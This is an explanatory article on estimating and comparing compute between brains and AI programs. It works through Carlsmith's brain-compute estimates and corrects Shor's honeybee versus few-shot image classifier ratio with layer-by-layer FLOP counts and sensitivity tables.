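# Comparing the compute of AI systems and animal brains when their tasks differ

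## What is compared, and how a brain's compute is estimated

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. Comparisons between an animal and an AI system look at how much compute each one uses on a task that both can do about equally well. For example, a honeybee can learn that one kind of flower picture leads to sugar water and then pick out new pictures of that kind, while a computer program can take in a few labelled images and then label new ones. If the two get about the same share right, we can ask which used less compute. The best-known attempt to answer this estimated that the program used about a thousand times less than the bee.

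An engineer can count the program's operations almost exactly but can only estimate the bee's compute, because its brain runs on electrical pulses and chemistry. The estimate is of how much arithmetic would do the same job. The program only sorts pictures, whereas the bee's brain was also keeping the animal in the air and keeping track of where the hive was, and on another day it might direct a dance that tells other bees where the food is.

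### Units

The unit on both sides is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in its version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The first is an amount and the second a speed, and they are easy to confuse. A classifier that needs 1e10 FLOP for a picture needs that amount whether the chip takes a millisecond over it or a minute. (1e10 is a 1 with ten zeros after it, or ten billion. The quantities here run over so many powers of ten that there is little point in worrying about factors of two.)

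Running compute is what a system uses to perform a task once, and training compute is what went into making it able to. The gap between them is large. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives figures for ResNet-152, an image classifier: about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. Training means running the network on example after example and adjusting it along the way, so the cost piles up. Anyone who charges the bee for one look at a picture therefore has to charge the program for one label and leave its training out, or else find something on the bee's side to set against the training. (Its life so far? The evolution of bees?)

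Energy is a separate quantity from compute, and confusing the two produces apparent contradictions. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match what it does. A V100, a data-centre chip that was current when he wrote, draws roughly 300 watts and performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s. On these figures, the brain uses 20 joules in one second and counts as 1e15 FLOP, while the chip uses 300 joules and performs 1e14 FLOP. If they did the same task equally well in that second, the brain would have used ten times the compute and a fifteenth of the energy. So brains can learn and adapt on orders of magnitude less energy than large AI models, as Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) hold in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, even if a program uses a thousandth of a bee's compute.

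FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed at which a machine moves data, which in practice often limit a system before arithmetic does. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths it needed, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume a machine with enough memory, data-transfer speed and any other resources it needs besides FLOP/s.

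### From synapses to FLOP/s

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate the brain's compute in a study for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which builds a figure up from cells. Another method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina. The other two derive an upper limit from physics and the brain's energy supply, and an estimate from how much the brain's parts communicate.

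A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a long fibre whose branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. Modellers call the size and direction of this change the synaptic weight. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike.

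An enormous amount of chemistry goes on inside each of these cells, and a simulation of all of it would be hopeless. The mechanistic method gets around this with an argument about signalling. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect the animal's performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives the same signals and sends the same signals therefore does the cell's job, however much chemistry it omits. Put together such models for all the cells that take part, and the result performs the brain's tasks. The cost of the main signalling is then

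$$B = (S \times r \times c_s) + (N \times c_f)$$

where $B$ is the brain's compute in FLOP/s, $S$ is the number of synapses, $r$ is the average number of spikes that reach a synapse per second, $c_s$ is the FLOP needed to work out the effect of one such spike, $N$ is the number of neurons, and $c_f$ is the FLOP/s needed for one neuron's continual decision whether to fire.

A human brain has roughly 1e11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so $S$ is 1e14 to 1e15. The average firing rate, $r$, is more contentious. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. He settles on 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie (2003) calculated from the cortex's energy supply that its neurons can average only about 0.16 spikes per second, and that a rate of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally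 consumes. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Multiplying $S$ by $r$ gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. If the true rate were 10 per second, the top of that range would rise tenfold.

Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The minimum covers adding the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. No multiplication is needed because a spike is either present or absent. The maximum more than covers the rise and fall of a real synapse's effect over some milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar (2010) allots 40 FLOP. The first term of the formula is then between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

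The second term, for neurons, can be as large as the synapse term, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of a thousand or more. The synapse term counts operations only when a spike arrives, which is once a second or less, whereas a simulated neuron usually needs an update at every time step, commonly a thousand times per second. The more frequent updates roughly cancel the smaller number of neurons. Carlsmith allows each neuron between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s, so 1e11 neurons need 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as the synapse term.

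At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, about 3e14 synapses each receive 0.3 spikes per second, at 10 FLOP per spike, for a total near 1e15 FLOP/s. The 1e11 neurons, at 1e4 FLOP/s each, add another 1e15 FLOP/s. The sum, 2e15 FLOP/s, is close to Carlsmith's own best guess of around 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of this kind.

The estimate must also include compute for learning, since brains change their synapses as they work and learning a new task is one of the things they do. Researchers have no agreed model of how the brain learns. Several of the experts favoured roughly doubling the estimate for a brain that never changes, by analogy with the standard training method for artificial networks, where working out the adjustments takes about as much compute as running the network. New connections grow too slowly to matter much for compute. Adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5 per cent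 of the small spines on their neurons' branches in two weeks. Other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue or the activity of non-neuronal cells, are slower than spikes, less precise or rarer, and Carlsmith guesses that they add little. He therefore leaves the human range at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

That range is less certain than it looks, even though it spans four powers of ten. If a simulation had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would make 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second. Each would require at least one FLOP, putting the whole estimate above the range's current upper end. Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), also lists reasons for a lower estimate. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modeling each one may be unnecessary, and evolution could not redesign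 the brain from scratch when a better layout was available. On balance, he finds the reasons for lower figures more convincing.

For a bee, one puts the bee's neuron and synapse counts into the same formula. This assumes that a bee's synapse takes about as much arithmetic as a human one, which is plausible but untested. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had checked the method against any complete nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But there was still no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions, and lack of computing power did not seem to be the reason.

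### The choice of neuron model

Most of the disagreement about $c_f$ is about how detailed a model of a single neuron has to be. The table gives the compute that four candidate models require, counting only firing decisions.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit (ReLU), updated every 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
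| Hodgkin–Huxley model, whole cell as one compartment | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |
| Deep network fitted to one simulated cortical neuron | 20 billion | about 2e21 |

Engineers build most artificial networks from threshold units. A threshold unit adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Izhikevich's model uses two equations and reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing quickly at first and then slowing down under a steady input. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model uses a set of differential equations to describe the ion currents through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith thinks this model is already more than the job needs, and uses it as the top of his range.

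The last row is based on Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained artificial networks to predict the voltage and spikes of a very detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. This took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. If every neuron in the brain requires as much compute as the seven-layer network, the total is about 2e21 FLOP/s, twenty thousand times the top of the mechanistic range.

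Carlsmith treats this as a real warning but weak evidence by itself. The researchers thought a smaller network might do as well, and they were asking for very exact predictions of voltage and timing, a precision the brain's performance may not depend on. Also, a neuron that takes a lot of compute to predict isn't necessarily doing that much computation itself. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

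Carlsmith also reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that a neuron's dendrites should not add much compute. Dendrites are the branches that gather incoming signals, and they may do some processing before the signals reach the cell body. A neuron that sums 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold-like function requiring 10 FLOP uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead split over ten branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and applies its own function, and the cell body sums the ten results and applies one more function, the total is 1,120 FLOP. That is only 11 per cent more, although the second neuron can do more interesting things. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of such extra steps cannot exceed the number of inputs. The argument works best for estimates that count compute for every synapse at every time step,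 though. Carlsmith's estimate counts compute for synapses only when spikes arrive, so a hundred branches that need an update every millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred. He says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

### What is enough and what is needed

All of these figures are estimates of an amount of compute that would be enough, though less might do. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to go by. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, the builder knows that 100,000 are enough, but not whether fewer would be. If the old bridge is steel, there is no clear answer to how many bricks it is equivalent to until someone says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for the human brain's tasks, and puts the probability that more than 1e21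 FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent.

"Brain compute" in this sense is the FLOP/s sufficient to reproduce what a brain does across its tasks. Carlsmith was looking for enough compute to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, from reviewing a scientific paper to fixing software. A single task can need far less, either because some other method takes less compute than the brain's or because most of the brain is not involved in the task. Paul Christiano, another adviser, expected that neither reason applies to at least some human tasks, since the brain does them about as efficiently as possible and uses most of its resources on them. If he is right, the brain's figure is close to the true minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and picture-sorting does not look like a strong candidate.

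### The compute ratio

The bee comparison is meant to estimate a ratio, which is the compute attributed to the bee for a task divided by the compute a machine uses for the same task at similar performance.

$$R = \frac{B \times s \times t}{M}$$

$B$ is the brain's compute in FLOP/s, as above. $s$ is the task-relevant share, the fraction of that compute attributed to the task. $t$ is the time the animal spends on the task, in seconds, and $M$ is the machine's running compute for the task, in FLOP. When $R$ is above 1, the machine used less compute on the task than the brain.

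A human example shows how the parts combine. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so let $t$ be 0.1. With $B$ at 1e15 and the whole brain charged to the task, the person spends 1e14 FLOP on a picture. ResNet-152 spends 1e10, so $R$ is 10,000. Charge only a tenth of the brain, on the grounds that the rest was busy with other things, and $R$ falls to 1,000. Keep the tenth but let $B$ run over the full human range, and $R$ can be anything from 10 to 100,000. (Whether ResNet-152 really recognises pictures as well as a person is doubtful, so none of these is a finding.)

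$M$ and $B$ are both amounts of compute that suffice, but $B$ is less certain because it comes from a model of a brain that no one has built, while someone has run the program that $M$ describes. Any overestimate in $B$ raises $R$ by the same factor. If a thousandth of the estimated brain compute would do the same work, a ratio of 1,000 comes entirely from the overestimate and doesn't show that the machine needs less compute than the brain.

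Extreme values of $R$ are also easy to produce. Adding two numbers takes a person about a second and a computer one FLOP, so counting the whole brain's compute gives an $R$ of 1e15. This does not show that a machine with a human's abilities could be a million billion times smaller than a brain, because brains add in a very roundabout way that uses almost nothing of what they are good at.

Forecasters wanted $R$ because one of their well-known methods needed a value for it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model able to change the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute, most of Cotra's approaches start from the FLOP/s of the human brain and work towards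 the compute for a training run. This requires an exchange rate between brain compute and machine compute. Cotra assumed that the machine would need about ten times as much as the brain, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains as an allowance for digital brains being less efficient. Part of the support for her rate was a set of loose comparisons with animals. One compared a program that plays the video game StarCraft with a honeybee, since the two had similar running compute and seemed about equally impressive. *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked what they were supposed to be impressive at. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the same blog, judges the report's forecast date some twenty years too late and blames mainly an underestimate of how fast algorithms improve.

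When the same method is used to estimate both brains' compute, an error that scales both estimates equally cancels out of a prediction based on a measured ratio. To predict the machine's needs, a forecaster divides the human brain's compute by $R$. If the human figure is 1e15 FLOP/s and the bee comparison gives an $R$ of 1,000, the prediction is 1e12 FLOP/s. If neurons actually take a hundred times more compute to model than estimated, the human figure rises to 1e17, but the bee's figure rises by the same factor, so $R$ becomes 100,000 and the prediction is still 1e12. Errors in $s$ do not cancel, nor do mistakes about whether the bee and the program were doing the same task.

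## The honeybee comparison, step by step

The figure of a thousand comes from *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021), a study Eleni Shor did as an intern at Open Philanthropy and posted on the forum LessWrong under the username guicost. Shor wanted to check Cotra's claim that computer vision programs are about as capable as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of compute.

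The task is few-shot classification, which means sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. An n-way k-shot task has n categories and k examples of each. Shor wanted a task relevant to transformative AI, and a system that can learn a new category from one example has, in a small way, learned how to learn. The task also had to be unfamiliar enough that evolution had not already built in the answers, but natural enough that a bee's brain would not be very inefficient at it, as a human brain is at arithmetic. Few-shot classification seemed to meet both conditions, though Shor concedes that this case for it is not very strong. Shor chose the task mainly because biologists had already tested bees on something like it and engineers had tested programs.

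### What the bees did

In experiments that Shor considered, bees told symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones about 85 per cent of the time, recognised photographs of particular human faces, and learned to distinguish Monet's paintings from Picasso's. Shor instead chose an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2004) because its pictures of star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes were most like the ones that programs sort. The paintings were a close second choice. The symmetry task was too easy to compare with a modern image benchmark, and the face experiment did not test learning from a few examples.

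The bees flew through a maze of three chambers in a row. In the first, a bee saw a sample picture and flew through a hole in it into the second chamber. From there she could see, through a transparent wall, four more pictures on the back wall of the third chamber, one from each category. Each had a tube in its centre, and the tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The experimenters counted the first tube she landed on as her choice.

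During training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. Each bee had made about 80 rewarded visits by the third day, when the tests began. Over 1,132 visits, the bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The experimenters kept shuffling the four pictures so that the bees could not memorise a position. To rule out smell, they also ran a control in which all the pictures were the same and only one tube led to sugar. The bees then chose at random.

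Zhang and colleagues then ran two kinds of transfer test. In one, all the pictures were new but the right answer was still identical to the sample, and the bees did as well as before. In the other, the sample came from the old set and the four choices came from a new one, so none matched the sample exactly. A bee that had just seen one star-shaped flower, for example, had to land on a different star-shaped flower. The bees got about 60 per cent right, even though nobody had trained them to sort by category. Shor counts this as four-way one-shot classification.

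The experimenters still rewarded correct choices with sugar during the tests, because unrewarded bees stop coming. The bees could therefore have learned something during testing, and each made around 28 visits in a transfer test of the second kind. To limit this learning, the experimenters tested each bee for about two visits at a time, with more training on the original pictures in between.

The bees' score of 60 per cent is poor for finding an identical picture, and Shor suspects that poor eyesight explains it. A bee's eye has a resolution of perhaps 100 by 100 pixels, and the pictures on the far wall filled only part of its view. Shor estimates that a bee saw each picture at about 20 by 20 pixels, which would reduce a landscape to little more than a blur with a light half and a dark half. If eyesight is the reason, the score understates how well the bees learned.

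### The program, and a common scale for the scores

Shor looked for a program that worked on similarly coarse pictures and found candidates among those tested on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. Engineers train a program on 64 of the categories, tune it on 16 more, and test it on the remaining 20, which it has never encountered. In each test task, the program receives one or five labelled examples from each of five categories and must label further pictures.

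The program comes from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). Its network, ResNet-12, turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features. A simple classifier then uses the features of the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. Training adjusts the network so that boundaries drawn this way also work for categories it has not seen. The best version scored 72.8 per cent on five-way one-shot tasks, where guessing would score 20 per cent.

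The bees chose among four pictures, which is easier than choosing among five. Shor converted the two scores to a common scale by treating any classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, all with the same error rate. In a simple version of this model, each detector is wrong 21 per cent of the time, and the classifier picks at random among the categories whose detectors respond, or among all of them if none does. It gets 60 per cent right with four categories and 54 per cent with five. Shor's own conversion gave about 55 per cent. A cruder model gives a similar result. If the bees knew the answer on 47 per cent of visits and guessed on the others, they would score 60 per cent among four pictures and 57 per cent among five. The conversion is therefore reliable enough, but the bees' converted score is about 18 points below the program's.

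Shor knew about this gap. The program had the lowest score on the public list of results that Shor consulted in December 2020, so it was the closest match there. The bees' pictures may also have been harder, since two of the four categories were flowers that look very similar.

### The arithmetic

To estimate the bee brain's compute, Shor applied the formula from Carlsmith's mechanistic method to a bee's million neurons and billion synapses. Shor took the other values from the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for humans: 0.3 spikes per second at each synapse, 10 FLOP per spike, and 10,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's firing decisions.

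$$B = (10^9 \times 0.3 \times 10) + (10^6 \times 10^4) = 1.3 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

Shor attributed a third of this to the task because the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures involved in learning, contain about a third of the brain's neurons. That gives about 4e9 FLOP/s, or about 2e10 FLOP per choice at five seconds each.

Shor did not know how to work out the program's compute from the description of its network and so scaled it from a relative. ResNet-18, a similar but deeper network, needs about 5e8 FLOP for a picture 112 pixels square. Multiplying by 12/18 for the smaller number of layers and by (32/112)² for the smaller picture gives 2.7e7. (The post prints 122 where it should have 112, and arrives at 2e7.) The ratio is then

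$$R = \frac{2 \times 10^{10}}{2 \times 10^{7}} = 1{,}000$$

This comparison counts only running compute, not training compute, for both the AI system and the bees. It also leaves out the bees' many other abilities, an omission Shor thought was probably the largest bias against them. Shor had expected the bees to come out ahead.

### Counting the network layer by layer

The program's compute is the one quantity here that nobody has to guess. The count that follows is this reference's own calculation.

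Nearly all the arithmetic in ResNet-12 is convolution. A convolutional layer moves small filters across the picture, and at each position it multiplies the values under a filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. One multiplication and one addition make a multiply-accumulate, which is two FLOP. With filters three positions wide and three high, the cost of a layer is

$$M_{layer} = 2 \times W \times H \times 9 \times C_{in} \times C_{out}$$

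where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the picture at that layer, $C_{in}$ is the number of values that arrive for each position (three for a colour photograph), and $C_{out}$ is the number of filters. Width and height matter a great deal. A network that halves both at the start does a quarter of the work in every later layer.

Lee and colleagues describe four blocks of three convolutional layers, with a pooling step after each block that halves the width and height. The layers have 64 filters in the first block, then 160, 320 and 640. The picture stays at full size until the end of the first block. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmfewshot.classification.models.backbones.resnet12*, a public version of the code adapted from the program's original repository, has the same layout. It also has a shortcut around each block. These shortcuts take little compute, and the count includes them.

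| Block | Picture size | Filters per layer | Multiply-accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 77 million |
| 2 | 16 × 16 | 160 | 144 million |
| 3 | 8 × 8 | 320 | 151 million |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | 640 | 151 million |
| Total | | | 523 million |

The total is 1.05e9 FLOP per picture, which agrees with an independent figure. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) lists, for comparison, a ResNet-12 that needs 525.3 million multiply-accumulates for a picture of the same size. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two FLOP, that is also about 1.05e9 FLOP.

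So the program uses about fifty times more compute than Shor estimated. Most of the difference comes from the start of the network. ResNet-18 cuts the picture to a quarter of its width and height before the first block, so on a 32 by 32 picture its first block would work on 8 by 8 positions. The first block of ResNet-12 works on all 32 by 32, which is 16 times as many. Having more filters per layer raises the compute by about a quarter. The starting figure of 5e8 also seems to be a count of multiply-accumulates, since a standard ResNet-18 needs about 4.9e8 of those for a picture of that size, and converting them to FLOP doubles the figure. The misprint and the rounding account for the rest.

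With this one correction and everything else as Shor had it, the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 21.

If the program had to work at the 20 by 20 pixels that the bees may have seen, the same network would use about 3.7e8 FLOP and the ratio would rise somewhat, to about 59. Nobody has reported how well the network would score on pictures that small.

### A program that scores what the bees score

The corrected ratio compares a program that scored 72.8 per cent with bees that scored about 55 per cent, so a program that only matched the bees could be much smaller.

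Lee and colleagues' results table also lists several small programs. On five-way one-shot CIFAR-FS, Prototypical Networks scored 55.5 per cent and Relation Networks scored 55.0 per cent, both using networks with only four convolutional layers. Both scores are almost equal to the bees' converted score. Shor missed these programs because the lowest score on the public list used for the comparison was 72.8 per cent.

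The network that produced the 55.5 per cent result is common in few-shot research. *A Study on Representation Transfer for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) describes it as four layers of 64 filters, each 3 by 3, with pooling after every layer. By the formula above, the four layers need 1.8, 9.4, 2.4 and 0.6 million multiply-accumulates for a 32 by 32 picture, or 2.8e7 FLOP in all. The layout implies 112,320 filter weights, which matches the number *TapNet* (2019) reports for the same network.

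The bees' ratio against this program is about 770, so the published figure of 1,000 is roughly right for this program, although the study never considered it. Shor's 2e7 FLOP was far too low for the network it was meant to describe, but it happens to be close to the compute of a network that matches the bees' performance.

The same results also show how much the ratio depends on accuracy. When Lee and colleagues ran Prototypical Networks on ResNet-12 instead of the small network, the score rose from 55.5 to 72.2 per cent, and the compute per picture rose 37-fold. If the bees' true ability is nearer 70 per cent than 55, the larger network is the better comparison, and the ratio is near 21.

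Networks with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of compute. On a similar benchmark with larger pictures, Lee and colleagues found that ResNet-12 did no better than the four-layer network when they left out the techniques that stop a large network from memorising its training pictures. A program could therefore score like the small network while using 37 times the compute. A commenter on Shor's post pointed out that engineers can also often cut a network's compute by a factor of ten with little loss. Wibowo and colleagues found something similar when they replaced ResNet-12 with a leaner network that needs 149 million multiply-accumulates. Average accuracy on their task, adding new categories without forgetting old ones, fell from 68.6 to 66.5 per cent. Using that network for the bee comparison would give a ratio of about 73.

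The comparison should use the known program that reaches the bees' level with the least compute, because the ratio is meant to measure how little compute the task takes. By that rule, even the 64-filter network may be too large. The table in Lee and colleagues also includes a program with 32 filters per layer that scored 58.9 per cent. With the same layout, it would need about 8e6 FLOP per picture, for a ratio near 2,700. However, it adapts to each new task by training further on the examples, and the per-picture figure leaves out that compute.

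### Five seconds against one picture

Shor chose five seconds for the bee's decision "somewhat arbitrarily", but the experiment sets an upper limit. Each test bout lasted ten minutes, during which about ten bees made about two visits each. If only one bee was in the maze at a time, a visit took at most 30 seconds, including the wait for the next bee. Flying in, crawling down the tube and drinking took up some of that, so the decision itself was shorter. The ratio is proportional to the decision time. With the larger network, it is 124 for 30 seconds, 4 for one second, and 0.4 for a tenth of a second, which is about the time in which a person can recognise a picture.

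During those seconds the bee sees five pictures, the sample and then four candidates, but the comparison counts only one for the program. Shor counts one because the program has already processed its labelled examples and keeps the results. That is fair for the way engineers run the benchmark. Lee and colleagues tested 75 new pictures against each set of five examples, so the examples add only about 7 per cent to the compute for each answer. A bee in the maze can't reuse earlier processing this way unless she remembers the choices from an earlier visit. A program in her position would have to process all five pictures, and comparing their features afterwards would take almost no compute. Counting five pictures instead of one cuts the ratio to 4 for ResNet-12 and to about 150 for the four-layer network.

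Bees also see a moving scene. Suppose the program had to process $f$ frames per second for as long as the bee was looking. The viewing time then appears on both sides and cancels:

$$R = \frac{B \times s \times t}{M_1 \times f \times t} = \frac{B \times s}{M_1 \times f}$$

where $M_1$ is the compute for one picture. For ResNet-12 this is about 4 divided by $f$. At one frame per second the ratio is 4, and at ten it is 0.4, which would mean that the bee used less compute than the program. The four-layer network still comes out ahead of the bee at ten frames per second, by a factor of 15.

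Counting ten frames per second for the program probably overstates the compute it needs, because it reaches its score from one still picture. It would likely do better with several views. But counting five seconds of brain activity for the bee and only one picture for the program is about as favourable to the program as the comparison could be. Five pictures per choice seems to me a fair compromise, but only in the sense that both sides then receive the same pictures once.

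### Which third of the brain

Shor treated the mushroom bodies as the main site of visual processing and learning in bees. They do handle learning, and they may contain somewhat more than a third of the brain's neurons. *Analysis of Synaptic Microcircuits in the Mushroom Bodies of the Honeybee* puts their share at over 40 per cent, or about 368,000 cells. The mushroom bodies also receive strong visual input, along with input from smell and some from taste.

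But the first stages of vision happen in the optic lobes. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, they contain about 430,000 of the roughly 810,000 neurons in a worker bee's brain. Leaving them out makes the comparison uneven, because almost all of the program's compute goes into turning pixels into features, and the optic lobes do the equivalent work in the bee. The simple classifier at the end, which is closer to what the mushroom bodies do, uses very little of the program's compute.

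The two counts add up to 798,000 neurons and leave only 12,000 for the rest of the brain, so the figures are very unlikely to all be exact. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* gives a total of about a million, which is the number Shor used. With that total, the optic lobes and mushroom bodies together hold about 80 per cent of the neurons. Attributing 80 per cent of the brain to the task, instead of a third, raises the ratio for ResNet-12 from 21 to about 50.

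Dividing the bee's compute among brain regions by neuron count is reasonable, since firing decisions make up 1e10 of its 1.3e10 FLOP/s. Shor notes that mushroom bodies may have more synapses per neuron than other regions, but synapses account for less than a quarter of the total.

Both regions do other work besides classifying images, so the true share could also be far below a third. Shor mentions Carlsmith's guess that people use between 0.3 and 10 per cent of their visual cortex to classify images. The same range applied to a bee's mushroom bodies would assign between 0.1 and 3 per cent of her brain to the task. Shor found these figures somewhat reassuring, because the bees seemed to compare unfavourably even with low estimates of the brain's compute. With the corrected count for ResNet-12, these percentages give ratios from 0.06 to 2.

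### How far the ratio can move

The table shows how the ratio changes across Carlsmith's full ranges and when the other inputs change. Each row changes one input and keeps Shor's values for the rest, except for the row that changes all three of Carlsmith's values at once. All the ratios were calculated for this report.

| Input | Values tried | Ratio with ResNet-12 (72.8% correct) | Ratio with four-layer network (55.5% correct) |
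|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 21 | 770 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 17 to 32 | 650 to 1,200 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | 16 to 64 | 610 to 2,400 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 to 1,000,000 | 5 to 1,600 | 180 to 59,000 |
| The three rows above together | all lowest to all highest | 0.3 to 1,800 | 12 to 65,000 |
| Share of the brain charged | 0.1% to 100% | 0.06 to 62 | 2 to 2,300 |
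| Viewing time | 0.1 to 30 seconds | 0.4 to 120 | 15 to 4,600 |
| Pictures the program processes | 50 to 1 | 0.4 to 21 | 15 to 770 |

The compute for firing decisions affects the estimate far more than the two synapse values do. Its range spans four orders of magnitude, and a bee has few enough synapses per neuron that firing decisions account for most of the total at the middle of the ranges. As with the human brain, most of the uncertainty is about how detailed a model of one neuron has to be.

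The ranges also don't cover the uncertainty from using human values for a bee. Shor cites evidence that small animals see faster changes than large animals do, which suggests that their neurons may fire more often. At 10 spikes per synapse per second, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, the bee's brain would use 1.1e11 FLOP/s and the ratio with ResNet-12 would be about 175.

Shor observed that a thousandfold gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates, which Carlsmith puts at about a factor of a hundred either way. The corrected gap for ResNet-12 is well inside that uncertainty, so we cannot tell from it whether the bee or the program uses less compute. The four-layer network uses less compute than the bee in every row of the table, but a combination of low values could still reverse that result. With the bottom of all three of Carlsmith's ranges, one second of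 viewing, and five pictures for the program, the ratio of the bee's compute to the network's is about 0.5.

If the comparison has to be reduced to one number, 150 is easier to defend than 1,000, because it matches the bees with a program that has the same score and counts the program's compute for all five pictures a bee sees on a visit. But Carlsmith's ranges alone allow anything from about 2 to 13,000. The figure also assumes that the bees' 60 per cent score reflects what they could tell apart, although a bee may know the right tube and land on another.

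## When an animal and a machine perform the same task

### Knowing the answer and giving it

Experiments record an animal's performance, which is the share of choices it actually gets right. A compute ratio should match the machine to the animal's ability, which is the share it would get right if it always tried, because the question is what a brain of that size is capable of. For example, a bee that can tell the pictures apart but prefers another tube gets the same score as a bee that cannot tell them apart.

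Suppose a bee in Zhang and colleagues' maze gets 90 per cent right when she attends to the four pictures, and lands on a tube at random when she doesn't. If she attends on a fraction $a$ of her visits, a score of 60 per cent means that

$$0.9a + 0.25(1 - a) = 0.6$$

and $a$ is 0.54. Her record looks the same as that of a bee who attends on every visit and is right 60 per cent of the time. But the program that equals her is a different one. The table converts three possible abilities to a five-picture task with the two simple models used earlier, and counts five pictures per choice for the program.

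| Ability when attending | Visits attended | Same ability, five pictures | Program with a similar score | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 54–57% | Four-layer network (55.5%) | 150 |
| 75% | 70% | 70–73% | ResNet-12 (72.8%) | 4 |
| 90% | 54% | 88–89% | Neither | Below 4, if the program needs more compute than ResNet-12 |

Either poor eyesight or lapses of attention could explain the maze results, since both could limit scores for identical and merely similar pictures to the same level. An experimenter could separate the two by enlarging the pictures, which would make errors from blur rarer but leave lapses as common as before.

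The bees scored about 85 per cent in the test with symmetrical shapes, which suggests a limit on how often their attention lapses. If guessing gave them 50 per cent, they must have attended on at least 70 per cent of trials, even if they never made a mistake while attending. If the bees in the maze attended as often, their ability would be 75 per cent or less. The two tests used different bees and different apparatus, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that 90 per cent is too high an estimate of the bees' ability and that ResNet-12 may still be their equal.

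### What else has to match

For a fair comparison, the animal and the machine need the same information. In the bee comparison, the program had a sharper picture, but the bee had longer to look. Viewpoint is the hardest part of the input to match, because animals move. *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions*, a news item from the Swiss technical university EPFL, describes a virtual-reality arena in which mice moved to get more informative views of partly hidden objects and adjusted their movements to how much they could see. A program has a harder task than these mice if it receives one fixed picture, and a much easier one if it receives the object's coordinates.

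The outputs also differ, since the program prints a label while the bee has to fly to a tube and land on it. Either the machine should control a body too, or the share of the bee's brain counted as relevant to the task should exclude the parts that control its body.

Scores need a correction for chance. A common one is

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

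which gives 47 per cent for the bees, 44 for the four-layer network and 66 for ResNet-12. With a fixed set of choices, chance is easy to work out. In a maze, someone has to release a program that moves at random and see how often it stumbles on the goal.

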